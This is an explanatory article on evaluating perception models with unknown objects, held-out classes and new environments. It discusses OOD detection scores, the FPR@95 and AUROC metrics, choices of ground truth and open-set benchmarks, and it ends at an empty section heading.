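# Testing perception models with unfamiliar objects, unseen classes and unexplored areas

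## What these tests ask of a perception system

A perception model is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that turns sensor data into labels. An image classifier labels a whole picture, a segmentation network labels every pixel, and an object detector draws labeled boxes around objects. The model's designers fix the list of labels before training, and the training pictures come from particular streets, cameras and seasons. Tests with unfamiliar objects, unseen classes and unexplored areas measure how the model handles pictures outside those labels or conditions, and especially whether its output indicates that something is wrong.

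*Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (Williams, De Martini and colleagues, 2024) shows a camera frame of a horse on a road. The paper's segmentation network uses the classes of Cityscapes, a standard collection of labelled street scenes. "Horse" is not among them, so the network has to give the horse's pixels some other class. The vehicle may drive on if that class is something static, and if it is another moving thing, the software that tracks and predicts movement will work from the wrong class. The only safe output is one that marks the label on those pixels as unreliable.

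An ordinary classifier has no such output. With $K$ classes it ends in $K$ numbers, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The softmax probabilities are positive and sum to one for any input, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability, so it always picks one of the $K$ classes. The prediction often looks confident too, because the exponential turns small gaps between logits into large ratios between probabilities. A class whose logit is three higher than another's gets about twenty times the probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average probability of 91% for the predicted digit.

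Adding a class called "something else" is difficult because someone has to supply its training examples, and there is no end to the things that are not on the list. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, give this as their reason for leaving the trained network unchanged and working on its outputs.

### What can be new about a picture

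Under semantic shift, the input shows a kind of thing outside the label set, such as a horse when the model has no label for horses. Under covariate shift, it shows known things under changed appearance, sensor, weather or place, such as a familiar street in fog. Training data come from a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ of pictures $X$ and labels $Y$. Covariate shift changes $P(X)$ but leaves $P(Y \mid X)$ the same, since a dog in fog is still a dog. Semantic shift changes the labels themselves, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out that this also changes the distribution of pictures, because new kinds of things look different.

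Definitions in the literature are a bit loose. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines semantic shift as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ with $P(X)$ held fixed, which is hard to reconcile with the horse example. The paper also treats the two shifts as separate axes along which a test image can move, and this idea is more useful than the definition and unaffected by the objection.

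"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) is the general term for inputs outside the classes or conditions a model was trained or specified to handle; all other inputs are "in-distribution" (ID). Researchers disagree about which kinds of difference make an input OOD, so a benchmark has to state its criterion.

Testers have three main ways of producing something new, and each mixes the shifts differently.

To test a model on unfamiliar objects, testers show it pictures of things outside its label set, usually from another dataset. They often train a network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, and then show it SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The two sets differ in framing, source and image statistics as well as in the objects they show. Wang and colleagues note the same mix of differences when scene photographs from the Places dataset serve as unknowns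 for a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of web images. A detector that separates such sets well may be responding to the style of the pictures as much as to their content.

Held-out classes avoid most of this. The tester removes some classes from a labelled dataset before training and brings them back at test time. Yang and colleagues give the textbook example of training on six of the ten handwritten digits and treating the other four as unknown. Since all the digits come from the same collection, the shift is almost purely semantic.

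New places are at the other end of the range. A model trained in one area is tested in another, where known classes such as roads and trees look unfamiliar and there are also things that nobody labelled. Williams and colleagues name both components, and their one frame contains both: the horse, and greenery that the network can't consistently assign to "vegetation" or "terrain", two classes it was trained on. The tester chooses the place but doesn't control how much of each component it contains. Using a robot in a new place also raises a regulatory question, because standards for autonomous vehicles refer to an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is specified to operate, and the new place may lie outside it.

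Holding out classes and importing other datasets began as practices in separate research communities. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, traces the field back to novelty detection, citing work from 2003. Novelty detection checks only whether a sample fits any training class, while open-set recognition also requires the system to classify the known samples correctly. Terrance Boult's group at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs formalized open-set recognition in 2013 with *Towards Open Set Recognition*, by Walter Scheirer, Boult and colleagues. The paper noted that almost all vision experiments until then had been "closed set", with every test class known at training time. Bendale (2016) extended the idea to deep networks with OpenMax, a layer that estimates the probability that an input comes from an unknown class. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty,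 Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the phrase "out-of-distribution detection". Hendrycks and Gimpel reused existing datasets as sources of unknowns, as did most later work under that name. Yang and colleagues hold that the two communities are solving the same problem for classification. Wang and colleagues found support for this by running each community's methods on the other's benchmarks, where methods that did well on one tended to do well on the other.

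### Falling accuracy and missing alarms

Suppose a segmentation network labels 92% of pixels correctly in its home city and 70% in another. These accuracy figures show that the network does worse on the new input, but they can't show whether its output gives any warning of the errors. The wrong 30% may have low confidence scores, in which case a fallback can catch them, or their scores may be no different from the rest.

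The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. A detector might flag every frame from the second city and score perfectly at recognising unfamiliar territory. If the network still labels 92% of the pixels there correctly, those flags are in practice false alarms. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) take this view of covariate shift in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image classifiers, where a blurry dog should still be classified as a dog. Wang and colleagues describe a tension between being robust to covariate shift and detecting it.

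The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) covers the two questions in separate chapters, one on working well beyond the training distribution and one on uncertainty. Which question a test can address depends on what is new. For an object from an unknown class, every one of the model's $K$ answers is wrong, so a test can only measure whether the model gives a warning. Accuracy on the known classes still matters, because adding warnings shouldn't make classification worse. In a new place, a test can address both questions.

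Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task from detecting wrong answers, and Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the two separately. A model can be wrong about an ordinary picture and right about a strange one, so the same two detectors may rank differently depending on whether they are scored on catching errors or on catching unfamiliar inputs.

### A score and a threshold

An OOD detector is nearly always a score plus a threshold. The score $S(x)$ gives each input, pixel or box a number, and here a higher number means more familiar. The detector accepts the input as known if $S(x) \ge \tau$ and flags it otherwise. In practice, people set $\tau$ using only known data, so that the detector accepts a high fraction of it, because nobody has a representative sample of the unknown in deployment. Three scores are common.

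**Maximum softmax probability (MSP)**, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the probability of the predicted class:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \, p(y=k \mid x)$$

The intuition is that no class stands out as clearly for an unfamiliar input. The noise that scored 91% can still fit this, because the score only has to rank inputs and real digits mostly scored higher. When Hendrycks and Gimpel showed scene photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average top probability was 72%. That is far too high as a probability of being right, since none of the classifier's answers could be right. But the score ranked pictures rather well, with the known picture scoring higher in about 95% of random pairs of one known and one unfamiliar picture.

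**The energy score** comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, and works on the logits before softmax normalises them:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}, \qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x)$$

$T$ is a temperature, and with $T=1$ the score is a smooth version of the largest logit. It is high when at least one class has a large logit. Softmax removes this information because its output depends only on the differences between logits. For example, logits of (9, 3, 1) and (5, −1, −3) both give an MSP of 0.997, but their energy scores are about 9 and 5. Liu and colleagues show the effect on two real images, a CIFAR-10 picture and a house number, which have MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

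**The Mahalanobis distance** leaves the outputs aside and looks at the features $f(x)$, here the vector of activations in the network's next-to-last layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean $\mu_c$ of the training features for each class $c$, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class:

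$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -\left(f(x)-\mu_c\right)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \left(f(x)-\mu_c\right)$$

Each class is a cloud of points, and the score is the input's distance from the closest cloud, with distance counting for less in directions where the clouds are wide. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unknowns, this score detected 54.5% of the unknown pictures at a threshold that accepted 95% of the known ones, compared with 32.5% for MSP. The much-cited 96.4% comes from a fuller method that also perturbs the input slightly and combines distances from several layers.

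### FPR@95 and AUROC on twenty pictures

The results tables mostly report two metrics, FPR@95 and AUROC. For image classification, FPR@95 is the share of unknown images that the detector accepts as known when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known images. Lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known image scores higher than a random unknown one, with ties counting half, as *In or Out?* (2023) explains. Chance gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

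Here is a made-up test with ten images on each side:

| | Scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| Known | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.84, 0.76, 0.62 |
| Unknown | 0.96, 0.80, 0.71, 0.66, 0.60, 0.55, 0.49, 0.44, 0.38, 0.31 |

No threshold can accept exactly 95% of ten known images, so it has to accept all ten, which puts it at 0.62. Four of the ten unknown images score at least that much, so FPR@95 is 40%. A single low-scoring known image can change this result considerably. Without the one at 0.62, the threshold would rise to 0.76 and accept only two unknown images. AUROC is calculated by comparing every known image with every unknown one. The known image scores higher in 89 of the 100 pairs, so AUROC is 0.89.

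The same twenty scores give an AUROC of 0.89, which sounds good, and a 40% miss rate, which sounds poor. Published results also look better or worse depending on the measure. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on six sets of unknowns and report that the average FPR@95 was much lower with energy than with MSP (33.0% against 51.0%), while the average AUROC was only slightly higher (91.9% against 90.9%). On house numbers alone, the better method depends on the measure, with energy ahead on FPR@95 (35.6% against 48.5%) and MSP slightly ahead on AUROC. Confidence intervals are needed to judge how far such differences exceed chance, and base rates to judge what happens when unknowns are rare.

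"False positive" in FPR means different things in different papers. Papers on image classification mostly call the known image positive, from Liang and colleagues in 2017 to *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). A false positive is then an unknown image accepted as known. Work on anomaly segmentation, where the task is to mark the odd pixels in a scene, usually calls the anomaly positive, and a false positive is a false alarm on something ordinary. Under this second convention, catching at least 95% of the unknowns in the toy test means catching all ten, so the detector has to flag every image scoring up to 0.96. That includes seven of the ten known images, which gives an "FPR@95" of 70% from the same scores.

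The split doesn't follow the two fields cleanly either. Zhang and colleagues work on image classification and treat OOD images as positive. They cite Hendrycks and Gimpel as precedent, but Hendrycks and Gimpel labelled known images positive in their main description and reported the area under the precision-recall curve with each class as positive. Some papers, including that of Lee and colleagues, report the true negative rate instead, which is 100% minus FPR@95, so Lee and colleagues' 54.5% is equivalent to an FPR@95 of 45.5%.

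Swapping the labels doesn't change AUROC, provided the sign of the score changes too. The sign varies between papers. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), for example, uses the negative of MSP, so a high score means anomalous. Swapping the labels in the toy test without changing the sign gives an AUROC of 0.11, which is easy to spot.

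## Deciding what the system should be expected to flag

Testers have to decide which test images the detector should flag before they can calculate FPR@95 or AUROC. Researchers define this ground truth in three ways. Under label-based ground truth, the detector should flag an image if its true class is missing from the model's label set. Under error-based ground truth, it should flag any image that the deployed model gets wrong, whatever the reason. Full-spectrum detection uses the label-based rule but adds images of known classes whose appearance has changed, and counts a flag on any of them as a mistake.

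| Test image | Label-based | Error-based | Full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown class | flag | flag | flag |
| Known class, usual appearance, model right | accept | accept | accept |
| Known class, usual appearance, model wrong | accept | flag | accept |
| Known class, changed appearance, model right | usually not in the test | accept | accept |
| Known class, changed appearance, model wrong | usually not in the test | flag | accept |

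### Going by the class

A label-based list depends only on the pictures and the label set, so retraining or replacing the model doesn't change it. The rule is also fairly clear for unknown classes. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue against this kind of ground truth in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, but they accept that a picture of a dinosaur is plainly outside the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A flag also has a definite meaning here, which is that the system has no name for the thing in the picture.

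The rule gets much vaguer once testers also count changed appearance as OOD. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps and recorded the accuracy of a ResNet-34, a standard image network. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. No step obviously marks where the images stop being in-distribution. A detector that flags every image at the first step rejects about four correct predictions for every wrong one.

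### Going by the model's errors

Guérin and colleagues propose to drop the question of where a distribution ends. For a model $f$ and a function $\Omega$ that gives the right answer for every input, they define the model's scope as

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

An ideal monitor accepts everything inside $D_f$ and flags everything outside it, a task called out-of-model-scope detection. The main argument for this approach is that a monitor exists to stop wrong answers before the rest of the system uses them, and that testers can measure this directly. They already have the labelled images and model predictions this requires, so they don't need a proxy.

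The paper tests the proxy by simulating a detector that makes no mistakes under label-based ground truth and counting the model errors it catches. The experiment pairs 27 sets of OOD images with two networks, giving 54 combinations. In the 18 combinations where the OOD images showed unknown classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. The missed errors were on known images, which a perfect label-based detector accepts by design. Under changed appearance and adversarial attacks (small alterations meant to fool the model), the detector caught a smaller share of errors and also flagged many images that the model had got right.

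The 93% depends on the mix of images, though. A classifier that is 94% accurate makes 6 errors on 100 known images. Adding 100 unknown images brings the total to 106 errors, of which the perfect detector catches 100. With only 10 unknown images, it would catch 10 of 16. Most benchmarks contain a far higher proportion of unknowns than a working system is likely to encounter, so they make the proxy look better than it would be in use.

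### Two detectors on a thousand images

Two detectors can also rank differently under the two ground truths. Suppose a test has 800 known and 200 unknown images, and the model classifies 720 of the known ones correctly.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown images flagged (of 200) | 180 | 140 |
| Misclassified known images flagged (of 80) | 4 | 60 |
| Correctly classified known images flagged (of 720) | 36 | 40 |
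| Images accepted | 780 | 760 |
| Wrong answers among the accepted images | 96 (12.3%) | 80 (10.5%) |

A is better by the label-based count. It finds 90% of the unknowns, compared with 70% for B, and raises false alarms on 5% of the known images, compared with 12.5%. But 60 of B's 100 false alarms are on images that the model got wrong. B catches 200 of the model's 280 wrong answers and A catches 184, so B leaves fewer errors in the accepted output. B discards only four more right answers than A.

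B's lead also depends on the ratio of unknown to known images. If the flagging rates stay the same and the number of unknown images grows, A's accepted output becomes cleaner than B's at about 277 unknown images to 800 known ones.

### How the ranking changes with the cause

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, ran a large comparison with error-based ground truth. The known classes were the thousand in ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet. Eight datasets supplied unknown classes, including house numbers, textures, scenes, plants and animals. Four more showed known classes with a changed appearance: a newer collection of similar photographs (ImageNetV2), sketches, artistic renditions (ImageNet-R), and photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong.

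One study combined several classifiers with five detectors that work on an already trained network. Three of the detectors, MSP, the energy score and the largest logit, use only the network's outputs. GradNorm uses gradients, and ViM combines logits with features. The study set the threshold to accept 95% of the ordinary known images that the classifier got right, instead of the usual 95% of all ordinary known images.

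No detector won everywhere:

- On misclassified images with the usual appearance, MSP wrongly accepted the fewest, whichever classifier it was paired with.
- On known classes with changed appearance, MSP was generally the best at separating right answers from wrong ones.
- On unknown classes there was no overall winner. MSP fell behind when the classifier was very accurate, but it was the best detector for a version of CLIP, a model pretrained on web images and their captions.

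Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the oldest and simplest score, did best at finding errors on known classes. Newer scores beat it only on unknown classes, and only with some classifiers. A plausible reason is that training pushes the softmax probabilities towards the right known label, so a low top probability is fairly direct evidence that the label may be wrong. Every detector accepted fewer unknowns when the threshold was set using only correctly classified images, and MSP improved the most, which brought it level with the newer methods.

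Averly and Chao also report that errors on changed images are easier to detect when the classifier is more accurate on those images. This is hard to judge from their F1 score, which combines precision and recall in accepting right answers, because it rises with accuracy even if the detector rejects nothing. A detector that accepts every image has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the classifier's accuracy $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. On ImageNet-R, the standard ResNet-50 is right 36.2% of the time and the CLIP version 60.6%, so accepting every image gives F1 scores of 0.53 and 0.75. Comparisons between detectors on the same classifier don't have this problem.

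A more basic problem with error-based ground truth is that each model has a different list of inputs to flag. A weak model makes many errors, some of them easy to spot, so a good detection score may partly reflect a poor classifier. Testers therefore have to report the model's accuracy alongside the detection score. When the output is a number, such as the distance to a runway, it is never exactly right, so the definition also needs a tolerance. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies the idea to landing aircraft by camera, accordingly describes the scope as the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate.

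A model can also be right by luck, and under an error-based test the system should then accept the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead proposes discarding the prediction, whether or not it is correct, whenever an input fails to activate the internal features on which the model's output normally relies. It calls such inputs "out-of-model-scope". Two papers on the same application thus use nearly the same term for different conditions, so a reported "out-of-model-scope" rate needs its definition next to it.

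### Full-spectrum detection and Outlier-Aware Accuracy

Full-spectrum detection treats a flag on a foggy street or a blurry photo of a dog as a false alarm, because such flags undo the work of making the model cope with such changes. The name comes from *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) by Yang, Zhou and Liu, and the OpenOOD benchmark has adopted the idea. A few researchers instead want every changed image flagged.

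Averly and Chao's figures for ImageNet-R show the problem with both positions. With the standard ResNet-50, accepting every image means accepting wrong answers 64% of the time, and flagging every image means losing the 36% that are right. MSP accepts 92.3% of these images with the CLIP version, against 71.6% with the standard ResNet-50. CLIP therefore looks worse if the aim is to flag every changed image, although it classifies far more of them correctly. Using full-spectrum ground truth in effect means assuming that the classifier can handle any change of appearance, which no current classifier does on all of these sets.

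Outlier-Aware Accuracy (OAA), which Wang and colleagues introduced, tries to reward robustness and detection together. Here "OOD" includes known classes with changed appearance. At a threshold $\tau$,

$$\text{OAA}(\tau) = \frac{n_{\text{accepted, right label}} + n_{\text{flagged, OOD, wrong label}}}{n_{\text{all test images}}}$$

The system earns a point for accepting a changed image that the model gets right and nothing for flagging it, which is the full-spectrum penalty. It also earns a point for flagging a changed image that the model gets wrong, as it would under error-based ground truth. It earns no point either way for an ordinary test image that the model gets wrong.

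This makes the metric depend on where the errors come from. In the example above, suppose all 800 known images have their usual appearance. A then gets 684 points for accepted right answers and 180 for flagged unknowns, an OAA of 86.4%, and B gets 680 and 140, or 82.0%. If the 80 misclassified images instead have changed appearance, flags on them also count, and the scores become 86.8% for A and 88.0% for B. Each detector behaves the same way in both cases, and the scores change only because the tester assigned the 80 images to a different dataset.

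Wang and colleagues average OAA over many thresholds. With ordinary training, MSP has the highest average, at 0.661 against 0.655 for energy. Energy was well ahead at detecting the change of appearance itself, with an AUROC of 87.0% on ImageNet-R against 80.5% for MSP. The 0.006 difference in average OAA is too small to establish that MSP is better, but energy's large lead in detection clearly doesn't carry over to OAA.

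### Whether the usual scores measure novelty at all

All of this assumes that detectors respond to unfamiliar things, if imperfectly. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) reject this assumption for all detectors built on an ordinary classifier. They argue that scores such as MSP and energy measure how unsure the model is about which known label to assign, while feature distances such as Mahalanobis measure whether the network's internal description of a picture is unusual. Neither measures whether the picture comes from a different distribution, and a classifier has no reason to learn features that would reveal this.

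Their simplest demonstration shows dogs to a network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it does with 95% accuracy. Nothing in the network's training required it to separate dogs from cats, so the two overlap almost completely in its features, and the Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

Uncertainty scores can be high for known images and low for unknown ones. Many ImageNet pictures show several things with valid labels, so the model is rightly unsure which to choose. When such pictures are the known images, the scores separate them from unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Models also often give confident answers on unknown images. Across 14 ImageNet models, uncertainty scores had an average FPR@95 of over 60%, so most unknown images passed as known.

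Li and colleagues also examined the standard remedies. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with an added "other" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Outlier exposure, which trains the model to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of outside images, improved detection on most sets of unknown classes. But it also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed, a problem that full-spectrum detection is meant to prevent.

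Wang and colleagues' results also support this. Outlier exposure scored close to the maximum on their small benchmarks but did worse than ordinary training on large ones, where the outside images used in training no longer resembled the unknowns in the test.

Modelling the probability of the known data doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose known values follow a normal distribution centred at 0 and unknown values follow one centred at 2, both with variance 1, and the score is the likelihood under a normal model centred at $\mu$. The model with $\mu = 0$ fits the known data perfectly, but it gives a known value of −2 the same score as an unknown value of 2. Detection is best as $\mu$ goes to minus infinity, because the score then always falls as the value rises, even though the model fits the known data very badly.

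A score that doesn't measure novelty can still be useful if it correlates with novelty, as MSP did with scene photographs and CIFAR-10 pictures, but the correlation depends on the unknowns. Li and colleagues accept that these detectors do reasonably well on some benchmarks, and that pretraining on many classes generally helps. They also found that selecting the feature directions that best reveal one set of unknowns raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but made detection worse on other sets. A good benchmark result is therefore evidence about unknowns like those in the benchmark, and only weak evidence about others.

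Another reply is to use error-based ground truth. If the monitor's job is to catch wrong answers, uncertainty about the label is the right thing to measure, and Averly and Chao's results for MSP on known classes support this. An ambiguous image with a low score is then a false alarm only if the model classified it correctly. This answers only half of the objection, because the model's confident answers on unknown images are still wrong and count as misses under all three ground truths.

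Some of the error that Li and colleagues call irreducible might be reducible. They estimate it with a linear classifier trained on both known and unknown images, and a more flexible classifier might separate the two better. For the largest model they tried, the estimate was a little over 5%, so the features contained most of the information needed, and the difficulty was in finding it without training on the unknowns.

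Their own proposal, to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, has the same difficulty. By Bayes' rule it requires the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, and nobody can specify the numerator without assuming something about what the unknowns look like. Li and colleagues are right that the methods are at fault, but the task also looks hard, although they say it isn't fundamentally difficult.

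### Matching the ground truth to what follows a flag

The choice of ground truth should depend on what the system does after it flags an input. If it only discards the answer and uses a fallback, such as a human check or a second sensor, error-based ground truth fits, because the fallback is worth using whenever the answer would have been wrong. If the system responds in a way that only makes sense for new things, such as storing images to define a new class or treating an object as an obstacle of unknown type, the ground truth should be label-based. Annotators defining new classes would waste time on a misclassified truck, for example, because trucks already have a class.

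Full-spectrum ground truth suits a system that is supposed to keep working through changes of weather and place, and whose flag interrupts the whole operation, for example by stopping the vehicle. One misread frame is not a reason to stop such a system. Testers who choose this ground truth have to report the model's accuracy on the changed images separately, because the detector is scored as correct for accepting those images even where the model is wrong.

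Under error-based ground truth, the better detector can depend on how much harm each type of error does. Suppose detector A lets through 20 unknown images and 76 misclassified known ones, while B lets through 60 and 20. B lets through fewer in total, but A is the better choice if an accepted unknown does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a misclassified known image. Many systems also use the same flag for several purposes, so it is worth recording whether each test image's class is known, whether its appearance has changed, and whether the model got it right. Testers can then calculate the results under all three ground truths without running the test again.

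## Holding out classes from a labelled dataset

A labelled dataset contains the ground truth for a label-based test, because its annotators have named what each image shows. The tester picks some classes as unknowns, deletes every training image of them, trains a model on the remaining classes, and tests it on new images from both groups. The standard test on CIFAR-10 has six known classes and four unknown ones. On TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, 20 are known and 180 unknown. The held-out classes must not be used for tuning either. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, set aside a fifth of the known-class training images and chose their training settings by accuracy on those images.

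When the unknowns are classes held out from the same dataset, known and unknown images share cameras, sources and annotators, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the dataset. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) reports results that suggest how much this matters. With CIFAR-100 (a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10) as the known data and handwritten digits as unknowns, the Mahalanobis score found 19% of the digits at a 5% false-alarm rate. After outlier exposure to some of the digits, it found 100% of the others. When the unknowns were held-out CIFAR-100 classes, outlier exposure to some of them raised detection of the rest only from 40% to 41%. A few digits are probably enough to teach a network what the digit dataset looks like, but held-out classes don't differ from the known ones in this way.

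The main drawback is the time spent retraining. On small datasets Vaze and colleagues needed two to six hours per split on one graphics card, and on datasets of birds, cars and aircraft one to two days, so five splits of the latter would take five to ten days for a single method. The retrained network also covers fewer classes than the one people will use. A street classifier trained without buses may draw the boundary of "truck" differently from the full model, because it was never trained to separate trucks from buses. The test therefore evaluates a training recipe and a detector rather than the deployed network.

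### Choosing the classes to remove

The simplest method is to draw the held-out classes at random, usually five times. There are 210 ways to hold out four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Cats resemble dogs, and automobiles resemble trucks. Of the 210 draws, 60 (29%) hold out exactly one class from each of these pairs, and 46 (22%) split neither pair. A tester who draws one of the 46 probably gets an easier test, but cannot tell this from the score.

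In Vaze and colleagues' experiments on TinyImageNet, the standard deviation of AUROC across five random splits was between 1.4 and 3.0 points, depending on the method. In a later comparison on the same benchmark, the two best methods were half a point apart. A lead that small on a single split is weak evidence that one method is better. Running all methods on the same splits and comparing them split by split removes the variation that affects them all equally.

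The alternative is to choose unknown classes by their similarity to the known ones. Vaze and colleagues took this approach in the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), which covers ImageNet and three fine-grained datasets, each made up of variants of one kind of thing. For ImageNet, they used its class hierarchy, which comes from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They measured the distance between two classes as the length of the path between them in the hierarchy. They then added up each candidate's distances to all 1,000 known classes, sorted the candidates by the total, and selected 1,000 "easy" and 1,000 "hard" unknown classes.

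However, a candidate class can have a large total distance even if it is very close to one known class. Suppose there are five known classes. Candidate A is at distance 2 from one of them and 14 from each of the other four, while candidate B is at distance 10 from all five. A's total is 58 and B's is 50, so A counts as easier. If the candidates were ranked by distance to the nearest known class, B would count as easier.

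For the bird dataset, CUB, they used visual attributes. Annotators had marked each image for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, so each class has a row of 312 frequencies, and birds in classes with similar rows look alike. The attributes are closer to a network's input than a tree of word meanings is, but few datasets have them.

| SSB dataset | Known classes | Unknown: easy / medium / hard | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard |
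|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 100 | 32 / 34 / 34 | 88.3% | 79.3% |
| Stanford Cars | 98 | 76 / – / 22 | 94.0% | 82.2% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 50 | 20 / 17 / 13 | 90.7% | 82.6% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 / – / 1,000 | 80.3% | 75.1% |

The AUROC values are from Wang and colleagues, who reran the benchmark using the largest logit as the score. Vaze and colleagues count medium classes as hard when reporting results. The ImageNet part needs no retraining because its known classes are the ones that standard ImageNet models already use. However, some of its "unknown" images show known classes.

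There is no correct number of classes to hold out, but leaving very few known classes causes a problem. One popular benchmark trains a network on four classes, such as airplane, automobile, ship and truck, and then tests whether it recognises bicycles, bees and babies as new. Vaze and colleagues argue that four such classes can't teach a network what counts as a class, whereas a hundred bird species give it a much better idea of which differences matter.

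### Openness

In their 2013 paper on open-set recognition, Scheirer, Boult and colleagues proposed a measure of how open a test is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\,N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}} + N_{\text{target}}}}$$

$N_{\text{train}}$ is the number of classes in training, $N_{\text{target}}$ the number of classes the system has to recognise, and $N_{\text{test}}$ the number of classes in the test, both known and unknown. With 20 known and 20 unknown classes, $N_{\text{train}}$ and $N_{\text{target}}$ are both 20 and $N_{\text{test}}$ is 40, so openness is $1 - \sqrt{40/60} \approx 0.18$. Openness is 0 when there are no unknown classes and approaches 1 as their number grows.

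The formula uses only counts, so it gives the same value however similar the unknown classes are to the known ones. The small benchmarks in Vaze and colleagues' paper show how little that value reflects difficulty. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 take four known classes from CIFAR-10 and 10 or 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100.

| Benchmark | Known | Unknown | Openness | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 0.13 | 93.6% |
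| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 0.33 | 97.9% |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 0.63 | 96.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 0.57 | 83.0% |

These rows also differ in their images and networks, but the ImageNet tests all use the same known classes. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 raised openness from 0.18 to 0.59 but lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. The easy and hard splits both have an openness of 0.18, yet AUROC was 5 to 6 points lower on the hard one. On Stanford Cars, openness is actually higher for the easy split (0.15) than for the hard one (0.05).

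### Accuracy on the known classes

Vaze and colleagues also found that networks which classify the known classes more accurately tend to be better at detecting unknown ones. Across three methods and several small benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. Pooling the benchmarks may inflate this, because an easy dataset raises both measures. But the correlation was almost as high (0.93) when they improved the training of one network on TinyImageNet step by step and kept the scoring rule the same. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 84.2%, and AUROC from 69.6% to 83.0%.

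This undermines much reported progress. Most papers compared their methods with a baseline AUROC of 57.7% on TinyImageNet, which came from networks trained for only 30 passes through the data. With longer training and stronger augmentation (random changes to the training images), the plain classifier came within 0.03 points of a much more elaborate method retrained in a similar way, on average over six benchmarks. This is another reason to report known-class accuracy, since readers otherwise can't tell a better detector from a better-trained classifier.

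Vaze and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a classifier with lower test error is probably better calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, so low confidence becomes a more useful warning. This explanation is incomplete, because good calibration on known classes doesn't guarantee anything about unknown ones. The second is that training makes the feature vector longer for known images but keeps it short for confusing ones, and unknown images seem to behave like the confusing ones. That would also explain why the largest logit often beats MSP, since softmax discards most of the information about length.

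The relationship is weaker on large datasets. Across a range of architectures trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for the hard split and 0.63 for the easy one. Wang and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the original paper, report a positive relationship on small datasets but an inverse one on large datasets. They compared training methods, while the earlier ImageNet study compared architectures, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

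There is also some evidence that detection can improve without better classification. *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports AUROC 1 to 2 points above Vaze and colleagues' method on both the easy and hard fine-grained splits, with known-class accuracy maintained. But SSB has only one fixed choice of known classes per dataset, so a gain this small might not hold for a different choice. I would read the original finding more as a reason to train the baseline properly than as a general rule about detectors.

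### Cross-validation and class families

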